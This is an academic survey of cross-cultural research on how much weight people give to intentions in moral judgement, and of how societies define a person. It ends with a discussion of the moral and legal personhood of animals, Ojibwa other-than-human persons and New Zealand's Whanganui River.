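The groups may also have disagreed about what happened in the stories. Yasawans rated the accidents, on average, as neither deliberate nor accidental, while the other groups rated them more than a point closer to accidental. McNamara and colleagues note that Yasawans believe in sorcery and may suspect a hidden intention behind an apparent accident. If so, part of the difference comes from how Yasawans explain apparent accidents, not from how much they would excuse a real one.

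People elsewhere also infer intentions from outcomes. Kupfer and colleagues (2026), in *Mental states*, call this "backwards inference" and cite evidence that observers judge someone more careless if their act turns out to do severe harm. A well-known example is the side-effect effect, which the philosopher Joshua Knobe described in 2003. People more readily call a side effect intentional if it is bad. Suppose the head of a company approves a plan purely for profit, knowing it will affect a forest. People are more likely to call the effect intentional if the plan damages the forest than if it helps it. A researcher who labels a story "accident" therefore can't assume that listeners will understand it as one.

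In a second experiment, McNamara and colleagues tried to draw attention to thoughts. Before judging each story, 72 Yasawans and 132 Canadian students listed either thoughts or actions that God would or would not want from them. The Yasawans also did this for their ancestor spirits. Yasawans who had just listed thoughts rated failed attempts 0.76 points worse, and 0.97 points more deserving of punishment, than those who had listed actions. Their ratings of accidents did not change significantly, and neither list had a clear effect on the Canadians. The researchers conclude that Yasawans can use intentions much as North Americans do, but that intentions come to mind less readily in a society that discourages talk about them.

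This supports a difference in use, but the experiment has a weakness. Participants also had to say whether God would punish them for bad thoughts. Answering yes reminded them that bad thoughts can be punished, as well as that people have thoughts. The Yasawans may therefore have been using a religious standard that they would not normally apply to their neighbours.

### What the answers meant

The anthropologist Dan Sperber doubted that the ten-society study had measured moral judgement in a comparable way. In *How not to combine ethnography and experiments*, a post on the Cognition and Culture website, he argued that notions such as "bad person", "on purpose" and "punish" probably differ too much between societies for researchers to compare the answers numerically. The Yasawans had rated nearly every act equally mildly, perhaps because they thought the proper way to answer was to keep pointing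 to the middle of the scale. The theft story was also set among strangers, whereas nearly all Yasawans know one another and tend to regard stealing from outsiders as less serious.

Barrett conceded in reply that some or even all of the variation might come from how people interpreted the stories, and said the study was meant to document the variation, not to explain it. Barrett claimed only that "this is what you get when you ask the questions we asked" in those ten places. But Barrett was fairly confident that the answers expressed moral judgements of some kind. Experienced ethnographers had worked at every site and had helped to write and translate the stories. Participants who called an act very bad also tended to say that the person deserved punishment and would lose others' respect, which suggests that they meant "bad" in a moral sense.

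This is a good answer to the worry that "bad" meant something non-moral, but it doesn't address the worry about the scale. In *Cultural variation in the mitigation of moral judgments*, the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier points out a pattern in the study's supplement that makes the Yasawan result harder to interpret. Yasawans tended to judge more intentional acts as worse and more deserving of punishment, but they thought less intentional acts would do more damage to a person's reputation. Combining the three ratings would partly cancel out these tendencies, so the lack of an overall effect doesn't show that intention made no difference to them.

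Other results count against Sperber's suggestion that the Yasawans simply kept pointing to the middle of the scale. They judged the man who hit someone in self-defence more mildly than the man with no excuse, and in the later study they distinguished accidents, failed attempts and deliberate harms. A general reluctance to use the ends of the scale also couldn't make accidents look worse than failed attempts, since it would shrink the gap between them without reversing it. But McNamara and colleagues adapted many of their stories and questions from the ten-society study, so any misunderstanding of that material could affect both studies.

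There is therefore good evidence that Yasawans answer differently, and fairly good evidence that they give intentions less weight. The evidence is weaker for the Himba, whom McNamara and colleagues did not study. Sperber wanted anthropologists to find out which harms people in each society judge differently when they are accidental, and only then design an experiment. This would make the results harder to compare between societies, but much easier to interpret within each one.

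### Kinship and strict liability

Curtin, Barrett and colleagues (2020), in *Kinship intensity and the use of mental states in moral judgment*, propose an explanation for the variation, if it is real, which is that people pay less attention to intentions where family institutions are strong. They call this strength kinship intensity. It is high where people live in extended families, belong to clans, marry cousins and own land collectively, and low where they live in independent nuclear families and form most of their ties with non-relatives.

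The first part of their argument concerns choosing whom to trust. In a village where everyone is connected by kinship, people already know one another's obligations, and even someone inclined to steal probably won't. Working out what that person is thinking takes effort and does little to help predict their behavior. In a city of strangers, a person's intentions are a much better guide to what they will do.

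The second part is that ignoring intentions can help keep the peace. Suppose a man from one clan kills a man from another. Neither clan disputes the death, but the killer's clan is certain it was an accident, the victim's clan is certain it was murder, and there is no neutral party to decide. If the compensation is the same either way, the clans have less to fight about. Curtin and colleagues also suggest that strong kinship sharpens the distinction between insiders and outsiders, so that people care less about outsiders' intentions. Their data can show whether strong kinship and inattention to intentions go together, but can't distinguish between these mechanisms.

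Curtin and colleagues looked first for strict liability, the rule that a person is responsible for a harm whether or not they intended it. They searched 4,706 paragraphs of ethnography covering 146 societies and found enough evidence to classify 38. Strict liability was clearly present in 16 of these, absent in 12 and intermediate in 10. Among the Suku of the Congo, for example, the killer's side owed two slaves for a killing, whether deliberate or accidental.

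The rule was evidently widespread, but 16 out of 38 is a poor estimate of how common it was, because the missing societies are unlikely to be a random selection. Also, three-quarters of the cases concerned deaths, which people may treat differently from lesser harms. The link with kinship was weak. A rise of one standard deviation in kinship intensity was associated with 40% higher odds of strict liability, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 34% lower odds to odds more than three times as high (p = 0.39).

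The second test used the answers from the ten-society study. An ethnographer at each site, who did not know the hypothesis, described local family practices, and three coders turned the descriptions into a kinship score. For theft, the estimated effect of high intent on the severity of judgement was:

effect of intent = 0.94 − 0.53 × kinship intensity

Intent made judgements 1.47 standard deviations harsher where kinship intensity was one standard deviation below average, but only 0.41 standard deviations harsher where it was one standard deviation above. Greater kinship intensity also reduced the effect of intent for hitting (by 0.30 standard deviations) and poisoning (by 0.22), but not reliably for forbidden food.

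These results rest on only ten societies, though they look stronger than the ethnographic ones. The statistical model included a separate general level of harshness for each society, but no differences in the weight of intent beyond those due to kinship and chance. This makes the result seem more certain than it is, because people in the same society may share other reasons for caring about intent. The weight of intent also does not consistently follow kinship scores. Yasawa and the Sursurunga of Papua New Guinea had the highest scores, yet intent shifted judgements by 0.08 standard deviations in Yasawa and by 0.85 among the Sursurunga. The Himba had weaker kinship than both but showed no significant effect of intent in the original analysis.

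Indo-Fijians are another difficulty for the kinship explanation. They have no kinship score in these studies, but McNamara and colleagues describe strong family ties and frequent reliance on relatives. Even so, Indo-Fijians gave more weight to intention than North Americans did. Kinship may well be part of the explanation, but in Fiji the norm against guessing at other people's thoughts fits the evidence better.

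### When intention stops counting

By 2021 Barrett doubted that societies differ greatly in how much they attend to minds overall. Barrett and Saxe argue that people everywhere consider intentions in some situations and disregard them in others. People in Madagascar believe that incest brings failed crops and child deaths whether or not the couple knew they were related, but they distinguish carefully between breaking a neighbour's bucket by accident and on purpose. Americans also hold people liable regardless of intent in some cases, known as strict liability, such as speeding or keeping a wild animal that injures someone.

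Barrett and Saxe also think that opacity of mind is easy to misread as indifference to intentions. In legal disputes, the Ku Waru of Papua New Guinea say that only God knows why someone committed an offence. But Ku Waru parents and children talk about lying and deceit more than North American families do, and warning others not to trust a stated intention shows concern about intentions.

The weight people give to intentions and outcomes also depends on the purpose of the judgement. According to Kupfer and colleagues, people rely mostly on mental states when they judge how wrong an act was, but give outcomes much more weight when they assign blame or punishment. American courts separate compensation, which a victim may receive even if nobody meant any harm, from punitive damages, which express outrage at the offender. Many of the ethnographic cases of strict liability concern compensation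 or revenge. Comparing a clan's rule about compensation with an American's opinion about how bad an act was therefore doesn't show that the clan sees no moral difference between murder and an accident.

Culture and context both affect how much weight people give to intent. In the original model, that weight varied about as much between the ten societies (a variance of 0.26) as between stories (0.25), which gives little reason to treat culture as the lesser influence. Barrett and Saxe go too far when they argue that context matters much more than culture. Their reason is that the societies differed more in how harshly they judged particular stories than in the weight they gave to intent, but people can disagree about how bad theft is and still agree about whether a mistake excuses it.

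### Groups as agents

In many societies, a group can be held responsible for harm caused by one of its members. Curtin and colleagues found evidence of collective guilt in 45 of the 71 societies they could classify. Among the Nivkh, hunter-gatherers of eastern Siberia, even an accidental killing obliged the victim's clan to kill the killer or another male of the killer's clan. Modern companies can also be held responsible for harm caused by their employees. Barrett and Saxe describe research in which American students applied a stricter standard of liability to a truck driver's accident if the trip was for business.

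People can hold a group liable without believing that it did anything. *Culture and the construal of agency* (Menon, Morris and colleagues, 1999) examined whom people regard as the cause by comparing newspaper reports of "rogue trader" scandals. American papers wrote more about the individual trader, while Japanese papers referred more to the organization. People in the United States and Hong Kong showed the same contrast when they read about a badly adjusted team member. A third study, in which either an individual or a group performed the same act, fitted the pattern.

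Morris, Menon and Ames (2001), in *Culturally Conferred Conceptions of Agency*, explain these results by what people in each society treat as an agent, meaning something that acts on its own intentions with some independence from its surroundings. In a survey they describe, students in Singapore were less likely than Americans to agree that individuals have free will and follow their own direction, but more likely to agree with parallel statements about organizations. Morris and colleagues think that Americans and Chinese people have ideas of both individual and group agents, but that the individual comes to mind more readily for Americans and the group for Chinese people. If so, the difference should vary with the situation.

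Later findings are mixed. *News reporting in the West and the East* compared the *New York Times* with Japan's *Yomiuri Shimbun* and found that the two newspapers explained adult crime differently, but it found no difference in their coverage of youth crime or media scandals. *Culture and institutional agency* (2014) even found that the idea of an organization with wishes, intentions and responsibilities was more salient to Americans than to Chinese participants. Its researchers distinguish institutions from groups, which may resolve part of the conflict. A family or a team is made up of people who know each other, while a corporation is closer to a legal person, and American law deals extensively with legal persons. "Group agency" may therefore be too broad a category to compare across countries.

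*Everyday Justice* (1992), by V. Lee Hamilton and Joseph Sanders, compared how people in Japan and the United States assign responsibility. Curtin and colleagues report that the Japanese participants gave intentions less weight than the Americans did, especially in some contexts. Lack of schooling can't explain the difference, since both populations are well educated. The comparison therefore complements studies of small-scale societies, where participants may be unfamiliar with questionnaires.

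People who hold a group responsible may still blame individuals in it. Zemba, Young and Morris (2006), in *Blaming leaders for organizational accidents*, examine why people might blame a manager who is known to have had no part in causing an accident. They propose a "proxy logic", in which the leader takes the blame on behalf of the organization. An American who blames a chief executive for a careless decision may give the same answer on a questionnaire as a Japanese observer who blames the executive only as the company's representative.

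People can also agree that an individual acted but disagree about what that involves. *Going for the Gold* analysed coverage of the 2000 and 2002 Olympics and found that both Japanese and American media explained performances mainly by people's actions. American accounts treated the athlete's agency as separate from the athlete's background and social and emotional experience. In Japanese accounts, agency included all of these, along with the athlete's weaknesses. This looks more like a difference in how agency is structured, which fits the view that people in some societies understand the self as independent and in others as connected to other people.

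## What makes a human being a person

Discussions of independent and connected selves can confuse three questions: what a self is, what a person is, and who is an individual human being. A newborn baby is clearly an individual human being. It probably has little idea of itself as separate from others, so in that sense it does not yet have much of a self. Societies differ on whether it is a person, with the standing, relations and duties they reserve for full members.

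Researchers often use "person" and "self" interchangeably. *Is the Western Conception of the Self "Peculiar" within the Context of the World Cultures?* (Spiro, 1993) lists seven things that scholars have meant by "self", including the whole individual, a soul or ego inside the individual, the individual's personality, and the awareness of being separate from other people. Two researchers can therefore appear to disagree about the self when one has analysed religious symbols and the other has watched how people behave.

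### Persons as holders of roles

The French sociologist Marcel Mauss made a similar distinction in his 1938 essay *A Category of the human mind*. Mauss thought that every human being who ever lived has been aware of having a body and being an individual. He left that awareness to psychologists and asked how the law, religion and customs of different societies had defined a person.

Marcel Mauss's first examples, in the translation published in *The Category of the Person* (Carrithers, Collins and Lukes, 1985), are societies in which a person was mainly the holder of a role. Each clan of the Zuni, a Pueblo people of the American Southwest, had a limited stock of names, many referring to parts of its totem animal. A name linked to the animal's right foreleg might belong to the north and rank first in honour, while one linked to the left foreleg belonged to the west and ranked second. Zuni speakers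 could not call someone just "brother"; they had to say "elder brother" or "younger brother", which established who ranked higher.

Among the Kwakiutl of the Pacific Northwest, nobles changed their names as they grew older and took on new functions. A man who killed the holder of a title in war, or seized his ceremonial robes or mask, could take over his names, goods, obligations and ancestors. Mauss wrote that the victor inherited the victim's "person". A person in this sense can pass from one man to another, so it can't be a self.

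Mauss then traced how Europeans came to think of persons differently. As Carrithers and colleagues summarize the argument, the Romans turned the role, or *persona* (originally a mask), into a legal person with general rights and duties, and Christianity added an inner conscience. Mauss credited philosophers with completing the change, Kant by making the individual's consciousness sacred and Fichte by making the self the basis of all knowledge and action.

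Later critics have called the Roman part of this history unfounded. Mauss also treated living societies as stages on the way to modern Europe, though he warned readers not to think of the Zuni or Kwakiutl as primitive. But his distinction between having a sense of self and having a particular concept of the person does not depend on the history being right.

### The bounded person

The anthropologist Geertz (1974), in *From the Native's Point of View*, gave the best-known description of the Western concept of the person. He wrote that Westerners see a person as a bounded and unique centre of awareness, emotion, judgement and action, separate from other such centres and from society and nature. He called this "a rather peculiar idea within the context of the world's cultures", but he thought every society has some idea of a human individual, as opposed to a rock, an animal, a rainstorm or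 a god.

Geertz compared three places where he had done fieldwork. In Java, people divided human life into inward feeling and outward behaviour, and tried to make both calm and refined. They regarded feeling as fundamentally the same in everyone, so it did not make a person unique. A young man whose wife had suddenly died greeted visitors with a fixed smile and told Geertz that one had to be "smooth inside and out".

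In Bali, every child received one of four birth-order names. After "fourth-born" the names started again, so a fifth child was also called "first-born". Stillborn children and those who died young counted too, so people could tell little about the order of living siblings from their names. Geertz took this and other naming systems as signs that the Balinese saw a person as the temporary occupant of a permanent position. He thought their word *lek*, often translated as "shame", was closer to stage fright, a fear that the individual would show through the role.

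In the Moroccan town of Sefrou, people identified one another by a *nisba*, a label formed from a place, tribe, family, trade or sect. The label that applied to someone depended on who they were with. One man was a Sefroui to his workmates in Fez and a Yazghi to people in Sefrou outside his tribe. Within the tribe he had three more labels, each used in a narrower circle. In Egypt he would have been a Maghrebi, a North African. People learned from these labels where he belonged, but almost nothing about what he was like.

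Geertz found that people in Sefrou, Morocco, defined a person by relations to others but were highly individualistic, even wilful, and pursued their own interests energetically. A society's concept of a person is therefore a poor guide to how independently its members behave. In his view, the Javanese, Balinese and Moroccan concepts differed from one another as much as each did from the Western one, so his essay gives little support to a simple contrast between the West and everyone else.

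### Persons made of substances and relations

McKim Marriott, an anthropologist of India, questioned whether persons everywhere have fixed boundaries. In a passage reproduced in *Kula Bodies*, he wrote that South Asians generally think of persons as "dividual", meaning divisible. In this view, persons absorb outside influences and give off particles of their own substance, which may reproduce something of their nature in others.

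*McKim Marriott's Theory of "Coded Substance"* (Levitt, 2011) describes a theory in which a person's moral code is part of their body. Ethnographers reported, for example, that Bengalis believe a woman's body changes when she marries and that her inborn code of conduct changes with it. In this theory, food, sex and ceremonies can also alter someone's moral qualities, so what people do is both a result of their nature and a cause of it.

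Scholars tested the theory against South Asian ideas of karma in a series of meetings between 1976 and 1982, with mixed results. In much of the Pali canon, the scriptures of Theravada Buddhism, people's karma is theirs alone, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that persons are divisible. In other passages, one person can transfer merit to another. Levitt thinks the theory fits stories about karma better than it fits philosophical writing. The theory is hard to test because, according to Marriott, South Asians take the idea too much for granted ever to state it. Researchers have to infer it from what people say and do, and another theory may explain the same behaviour.

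The British anthropologist Marilyn Strathern developed a different version for Melanesia in *The Gender of the Gift* (1988). In her account, a person is composed of the relations that produced him or her. A pig that a man gives away contains his wife's work as well as his own, so by giving it he detaches part of a relationship and makes it visible. Tsékénis's *Exploring the production of knowledge on African realities* applies this approach to the Grassfields of Cameroon. People there say that a man and a woman contribute equally to the substance of a foetus and that the father's "water" goes on feeding it during pregnancy. After the birth, the child eats food that both parents have produced, so in a fairly literal sense it consists of their joint work.

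Strathern thought that Melanesians do recognize individuals, and wrote that they conceive of persons "as dividually as they are individually". She also described the book as an attempt to imagine how Melanesians might analyse their own society, which is different from reporting what they believe. Views can also differ within a community. At mourning rituals on Normanby Island, in Papua New Guinea, participants dispute whether those making the exchanges should act as Christian individuals or as kin defined by their relations. According to *From dividual and individual selves to porous subjects* (Smith 2012), criticism of the contrast between individuals and dividuals was well established by the end of the twentieth century.

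Tsékénis describes a more moderate position, from the French anthropologist Louis Dumont. Every society contains individuals who speak, think and want things, and every society also has some idea of people as related to others. Societies differ in whether they value the individual or the social whole more highly. If Dumont is right, much of the variation is in how concepts of the person are used. Marriott's claim goes further and implies a difference in their structure, because it joins moral codes and bodies, which Western concepts of the person usually separate.

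### Persons by achievement and by role

Some philosophers have argued that a human being has to become a person. In *Person and Community in African Traditional Thought* (1984), the Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti described a tradition in which people become persons by taking part in the life of a community and carrying out its obligations. They can be persons to a greater or lesser degree, and some fail to become persons. Menkiti pointed to funerals as evidence, since many African communities mourn an elder elaborately and a small child hardly at all.

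The anthropologist Meyer Fortes gave a similar account of the Tallensi of northern Ghana. As Tsékénis explains, a Tallensi child enters society as an adult through initiation, but becomes a complete person only at death, when they join the ancestors.

The Ghanaian philosopher Kwame Gyekye objected in *Person and Community in African Thought* (1992) that Menkiti had given the community too much power. If a community creates persons, it can presumably refuse to, leaving individuals with no secure claim against it. Gyekye argued that, whatever their community thinks of them, people have reason, a moral sense and the ability to choose. A community helps them develop these capacities but does not create them. He called his view moderate communitarianism and wanted it to give individual rights a place alongside duties to others.

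Gyekye drew mainly on the thought of the Akan of Ghana, who may say that a cruel or dishonest man is "not a person". Gyekye interpreted this as a judgement of the man's conduct that leaves his rights intact. He also disputed the evidence from funerals. The Akan have other reasons for restraint when a baby dies, such as a fear that too much grief will prevent the mother from having another child.

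Part of this dispute is about what "person" means. Menkiti used the word for someone who has reached a certain moral standing and Gyekye for a being with certain capacities, so they could agree that a thief is a human being who has behaved badly. But they do disagree about rights. Menkiti wrote that African societies put an individual's duties first and treat rights as secondary, whereas Gyekye thought some rights should not depend on how well someone performs their duties. Neither surveyed ordinary people, and Menkiti gave little evidence for a claim about traditional thought across Africa.

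Confucian role ethics also treats personhood as something people achieve, but puts less emphasis on the community's judgment. Its main proponents, the American philosophers Henry Rosemont and Roger Ames, interpret early Confucian texts as saying that people are the roles they live, such as daughter, friend or teacher, and have no self separate from these roles. On this view, people become better persons by living their roles well, beginning in the family, which is why Ames prefers the term "human becomings".

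This interpretation is contested, and one difficulty comes from Mencius, a Confucian philosopher of the fourth century BCE. He argued that anyone who suddenly saw a child about to fall into a well would feel alarm, and not because they wanted to please the parents or win praise. The onlooker would feel this without having any particular role towards the child, which suggests that people share a moral capacity that does not come from their roles. A defender of the interpretation can reply that Mencius regarded such feelings only as "sprouts" that have to grow, and that they grow through relationships.

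Role ethics is a theory of what persons are and how they should live. Psychologists sometimes make a related claim about how people in Confucian societies experience themselves. *Selfhood and Identity in Confucianism, Taoism, Buddhism, and Hinduism* describes a "relational self", which is intensely aware of other people's presence and shares its group's pride and shame. Role ethics could still be a good account of a person even if many people in China or Japan did not experience themselves this way.

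### Newborns, outcasts and ancestors

Menkiti holds that a newborn is not yet a person, while Gyekye considers it one because it has the relevant capacities in undeveloped form. In role ethics, a baby has at least one role from birth, as somebody's son or daughter. Some societies assign a child a place even earlier. The Balinese count a stillborn child in the birth order, and Mauss reported that the Arunta of central Australia regard a baby as an ancestor reborn, often with its grandfather's name. A child can therefore have a place in society years before it has the duties of a full member. When people disagree about whether a baby is a person, it helps to ask whether they mean having a place or having those duties.

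An outcast has usually had a place and lost it. On Menkiti's account, this loss can count as failing at personhood, which is what worried Gyekye. In role ethics, someone cut off from family and friends has few roles left to live, and it is unclear what would remain to be respected. The answer may be that a stranger or a guest also has a role. In Marriott's theory, exclusion is a bodily matter. Levitt describes a Sanskrit text in which the low status of communities of polluted Brahmins appears to be contagious and to follow them from one life to the next.

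Concepts centred on the individual have not reliably protected outsiders either. Roman law treated citizens as legal persons but slaves as property. Luhrmann notes that people in the modern West have had to demonstrate full rationality to count as fully human, and that for many years others thought women and people with a different skin colour incapable of it. Basing personhood on capacities, as Gyekye does, protects everyone only if those in power accept that everyone has those capacities.

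The dead are the clearest example of persons who are not living human individuals. Some societies also recognize persons who were never human. Among the Tallensi, ancestors are more complete persons than their living descendants. Menkiti thought that the dead remain persons while people remember them, and then gradually cease to be persons. Among the Kwakiutl, ancestors live again in the people who inherit their names. A Tallensi ancestor is a person because of a position in a line of descent, while in Gyekye's account a living adult is a person because of a capacity for reason and moral judgement. These different reasons point to a difference of structure. If the difference were only one of extension, everyone would mean the same thing by "person", and some people would apply it to the dead as well.

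### Public doctrine and private experience

Most of this evidence comes from names, rituals, laws and philosophical texts. Spiro objects that anthropologists too often treat such material as a description of how people experience themselves. Theravada Buddhism teaches that there is no permanent self or soul, and Spiro had gone to Burma to find out how believing this affects people's lives. After a few months he discovered that the villagers did not believe it. They felt that they had selves, and they saw no point in earning merit for a future life if someone else would enjoy it. They also insisted that people bear the consequences only of their own acts, which would be odd if they regarded others as part of themselves.

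Spiro doubts Geertz's account of Bali for similar reasons. Americans also identify people by titles, such as assistant professor at a particular university, without assuming that the professor has no private life. The anthropologist Unni Wikan interviewed and observed Balinese people and found them preoccupied with what others were secretly thinking. They attributed about half of all deaths to black magic or poison from people close to them, so they kept their faces bright to avoid giving offence. After a guest had left, one teacher told Wikan how angry she had been behind her cheerful expression. The Balinese poise that Geertz attributed to stage fright could equally be a defence against sorcery.

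Experiments do not necessarily avoid the problem. Richard Shweder and Edmund Bourne asked people in Chicago and in the Indian state of Orissa (now Odisha) to describe people they knew. They counted how often the descriptions were abstract, such as "he is a good person", and how often they were concrete and tied to a relationship, such as "he supports his mother". They concluded that Indians do not separate a person from that person's role. In 1987 other researchers, Noricks and colleagues, repeated the American part with 83 randomly chosen people in Chico, California. Spiro gives these percentages:

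| Participants | Descriptions free of context | Abstract descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 72 | 75 |
| Chico, older participants | 57 | 43 |
| Orissa | 50 | 35 |

The older Californians were closer to the Indian villagers than to the people in Chicago. The Chicago group had only 17 members, all of them counselling psychologists, nursery teachers or college fraternity members. They described only the personalities of colleagues or fraternity brothers. The 70 participants in Orissa, half of whom were illiterate or had no formal schooling, described friends, neighbours or workmates, and the researchers asked them about behaviour as well. These differences could account for much of the gap. Spiro also points out that describing an acquaintance is not the same as describing oneself.

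Westerners' experience does not always match their own doctrine either. Students in San Diego who had lost a relative believed they should be strong and independent, and had tried to be, but they also felt that part of themselves had died.

Some of Spiro's other arguments are weaker. He suggests that the Balinese project their unconscious anger onto others. He admits this is conjecture, and it is at least as hard to check as Geertz's reading of their names. He also takes Geertz to imply that there are only two kinds of self, Western and non-Western, although Geertz had emphasized how much Java, Bali and Morocco differ. Finally, his objection does not apply to every ethnography. Spiro himself praises Fortes, who combined the study of Tallensi symbols with careful interviews and observation.

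The best reply to Spiro is that a concept of the person matters even when it does not match private experience. It can determine who inherits a name, whom a family mourns and who can make a claim against the community. Mauss set out to study such rules and said explicitly that he was not studying the sense of self. A Kwakiutl noble might have felt as separate from other people as a Roman citizen did, yet lived under very different rules. This reply defends Mauss better than it defends Geertz, who claimed to have found how people represent themselves to themselves.

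Luhrmann offers evidence that public ideas may shape experience as well. In a five-country project that included Weisman's survey, she and her colleagues also asked people whether thoughts can leave the mind and act on the world. The more strongly people endorsed such ideas, the more they reported hearing voices, seeing visions or sensing an invisible presence. The influence could also run the other way, since someone who has heard a spirit speak has good reason to decide that minds are open to outside influence. Either way, the link makes it unlikely that local ideas about the mind are only official doctrine.

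Other research supports a middle position. The Vezo of Madagascar insist that the adults who care for a child make it what it is, and that it comes to resemble its parents through their involvement with it. But when the anthropologist Rita Astuti told Vezo adults a story about an adopted girl, they expected her body to resemble those of her birth parents and her opinions to resemble those of the couple who raised her. In another study, the Vezo were more likely to say that a dead man misses his wife than that he gets hungry, especially if the researchers had encouraged them to think about religion. They seem to have had more than one way of thinking about a person, and the question affected which one they used.

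### Independent and interdependent selves

Psychologists have mostly studied the self through a distinction that Markus and Kitayama (1991) drew in *Culture and the Self*. People with an independent view see themselves as separate from their surroundings and defined by lasting inner traits, while those with an interdependent view see themselves mainly in relation to others. Markus and Kitayama attributed the independent view to much of American culture and many Western European cultures, and the interdependent view to Japanese and other Asian cultures, as well as African, Latin American and many southern European ones. They expected these views to affect how people think, feel and choose. For example, they predicted that people with an interdependent view would express less anger and pay more attention to how others will react.

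Markus and Kitayama's claim is about how people see themselves, so Spiro's objection to studying only symbols does not rule it out. But he is right that it puts most of the world into one category. Markus and Kitayama also conceded that even in the West, most people are much less self-reliant than their cultural ideal.

Daphna Oyserman, Heather Coon and Markus Kemmelmeier tested part of the contrast in *Rethinking Individualism and Collectivism* (2002), a meta-analysis of 83 studies that covered people's values more than their views of themselves. On average, White Americans valued personal independence more than people elsewhere and felt less duty to their groups. But they were no more individualistic than African Americans or Latinos, and no less collectivistic than Japanese or Koreans. Among the Asian groups, only the Chinese differed greatly from White Americans on both measures. These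 results fit poorly with a theory that had used Japan as a leading example, though local standards may have hidden a real difference, as with the Japanese ratings of conscientiousness.

Vivian Vignoles and a large international team designed a better questionnaire for *Beyond the "East–West" Dichotomy* (2016). They developed it with 2,924 students in 16 countries, then tested it on 7,279 adults from 55 cultural groups in 33 countries. The answers did not fall along a single line from independent to interdependent, or along two. They formed seven separate contrasts:

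| Area of life | More independent | More interdependent |
|---|---|---|
| Defining oneself | Being different | Being similar |
| Experiencing oneself | Self-contained | Connected to others |
| Making decisions | Directing oneself | Open to influence |
| Looking after oneself | Relying on oneself | Depending on others |
| Moving between situations | Staying consistent | Varying |
| Communicating | Expressing oneself | Keeping harmony |
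| Handling conflicts of interest | Putting oneself first | Putting others first |

Someone can be independent in one way and interdependent in another, for example by making decisions alone but putting the family's interests first. The same was true of whole groups. Some of the differences Markus and Kitayama predicted appeared, but the results did not fit a simple contrast between the West and the rest. Groups emphasized different combinations of independence and interdependence, depending on their society's individualism, their country's economic development and their religious heritage.

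These results are still self-reports, so they are open to the same doubts as other questionnaires. But they help make sense of places such as Sefrou, where, on Geertz's account, a man's public identity varied with the company he was in while he remained free to pursue his own interests. A single scale from independent to interdependent would have put him somewhere in the middle without showing either of these features.

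## Moral standing and personhood of animals, rivers and AI systems

Some societies recognize persons that were never human, and New Zealand has given a river the legal status of a person. People arguing about such cases tend to confuse three kinds of status. A being has moral standing if its interests count for their own sake. It is a person in a community if the members treat it as one of themselves, someone they have relationships with and duties towards. It is a legal person if it can hold rights and liabilities in law, for example by owning land or being sued.

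A being can have one kind of status without the others. Most people think it is wrong to torture a mouse, although a mouse has no duties to anyone and cannot own property. By contrast, *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes how a court can arrest a ship, hear a claim against it and order its sale to pay the claimant. Courts do this because the owner may live abroad or hide behind shell companies, and nobody has to believe that the ship has interests of its own. The Ojibwa whom the anthropologist Irving Hallowell knew in Canada attributed thunder to persons, but those persons had no rights in a Canadian court. A being that a community counts as a person rarely lacks moral standing altogether, because members of a community nearly always owe one another something.

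### Other-than-human persons

Hallowell introduced the phrase "other-than-human persons" in *Ojibwa Ontology, Behavior, and World View* (1960), an essay drawing on 1930s fieldwork along the Berens River. *A. Irving Hallowell's research on the Ojibwe animism* credits it with a large influence on later studies of animism. Hallowell noticed that social scientists used "person" and "human being" interchangeably, while the Ojibwa did not. The Ojibwa used the word "grandfather" for old men and also for powerful beings such as the sun and the characters in their myths. Both kinds of grandfather helped people in similar ways. An old man who named a child passed on a blessing he had received in a dream from one of the other-than-human grandfathers.

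The Ojibwa regarded only some things as alive or as persons. Their grammar puts stones in the same class as living things, so Hallowell asked an old man whether all the stones around them were alive. The man thought for a long while and answered, "No! But some are." He had seen one roll along behind his father during a ceremony. Hallowell concluded that the Ojibwa were open to evidence that a particular stone was alive, but had no theory that stones in general are.

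Other-than-human persons do not need a human shape. The Thunder Birds, who cause thunder, resemble hawks, but in one myth ten of them take human form and marry ten brothers. In Hallowell's account, every person has a lasting inner part, which is aware, remembers, wills and speaks, and an outward form that can change, so a sorcerer may appear as a bear. Humans differ from other persons in how much power they have, but not in kind.

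Among the Ojibwa, persons also had obligations to one another. Someone who received a blessing in a dream had to observe certain prohibitions in return. Hunters had to treat the animals they killed properly, for example by throwing the bones into water, or the "masters" of the species, who were persons themselves, would send no more game. Hunters also killed bears, which they treated in some ways as persons. They spoke to the bears in their dens, asked them to come out and die, and apologized. The Ojibwa thought they had to kill any windigo, a man-eating giant, but in one story a man fell ill because he had tortured a windigo after killing it. The Ojibwa could therefore kill some beings they treated as persons, but with restrictions on how they did it.

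Much of this looks like a difference in extension, meaning which beings count as persons. Many Western philosophers also expect a person to have awareness, memory, will and speech, and the Ojibwa found these traits in more kinds of beings. The idea that a person's form can change is harder to explain this way, because it affects what counts as evidence. If a bear may be a neighbour in another shape, nobody can tell by looking at it whether it is a person. This suggests some difference in the structure of the concept as well.

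Hallowell formulated the general account of persons himself, writing that the Ojibwa had not stated it abstractly, and he relied heavily on anecdotes. But he recorded what people did as well as their myths, so Spiro's complaint about inferring experience from symbols applies less to him than to Geertz. In one anecdote, an old man in a tent during a storm asked his wife whether she had heard what was said, referring to the thunder, and she replied that she hadn't caught it. Hallowell heard the story years later from someone else who had been in the tent, but it is still useful evidence because the couple were not explaining their beliefs to an anthropologist.

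### A river as a legal person

Māori communities along the Whanganui River, on New Zealand's North Island, have a saying, "I am the River and the River is me". In March 2017 the country's parliament settled their historical claims with the *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017*, which made the river a legal person. According to Kelly (2020), it was the first river in the world to become one.

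In the Act, Parliament recognized the river and its tributaries, under the name Te Awa Tupua, as "an indivisible and living whole" with physical and metaphysical elements. It also declared Te Awa Tupua a legal person, with all the rights, powers, duties and liabilities of one. The wording suggests that Parliament regarded the living whole as already existing and the legal person as its own creation.

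Two people speak for the river through an office they hold jointly, Te Pou Tupua, which the Act describes as the river's "human face". The iwi (Māori tribes) with interests in the river nominate one of them, a government minister nominates the other, and the two sides appoint both together. The first holders were Tariana Turia and Turama Hawira (Finlayson and Albert, 2017, *First Te Pou Tupua appointed*). Holders must act in the river's interests, and they manage its land and a fund for its health. A separate group of up to 17 people draws up a strategy for the river. Its members represent iwi, local councils, tourism, conservation and an electricity company, among others.

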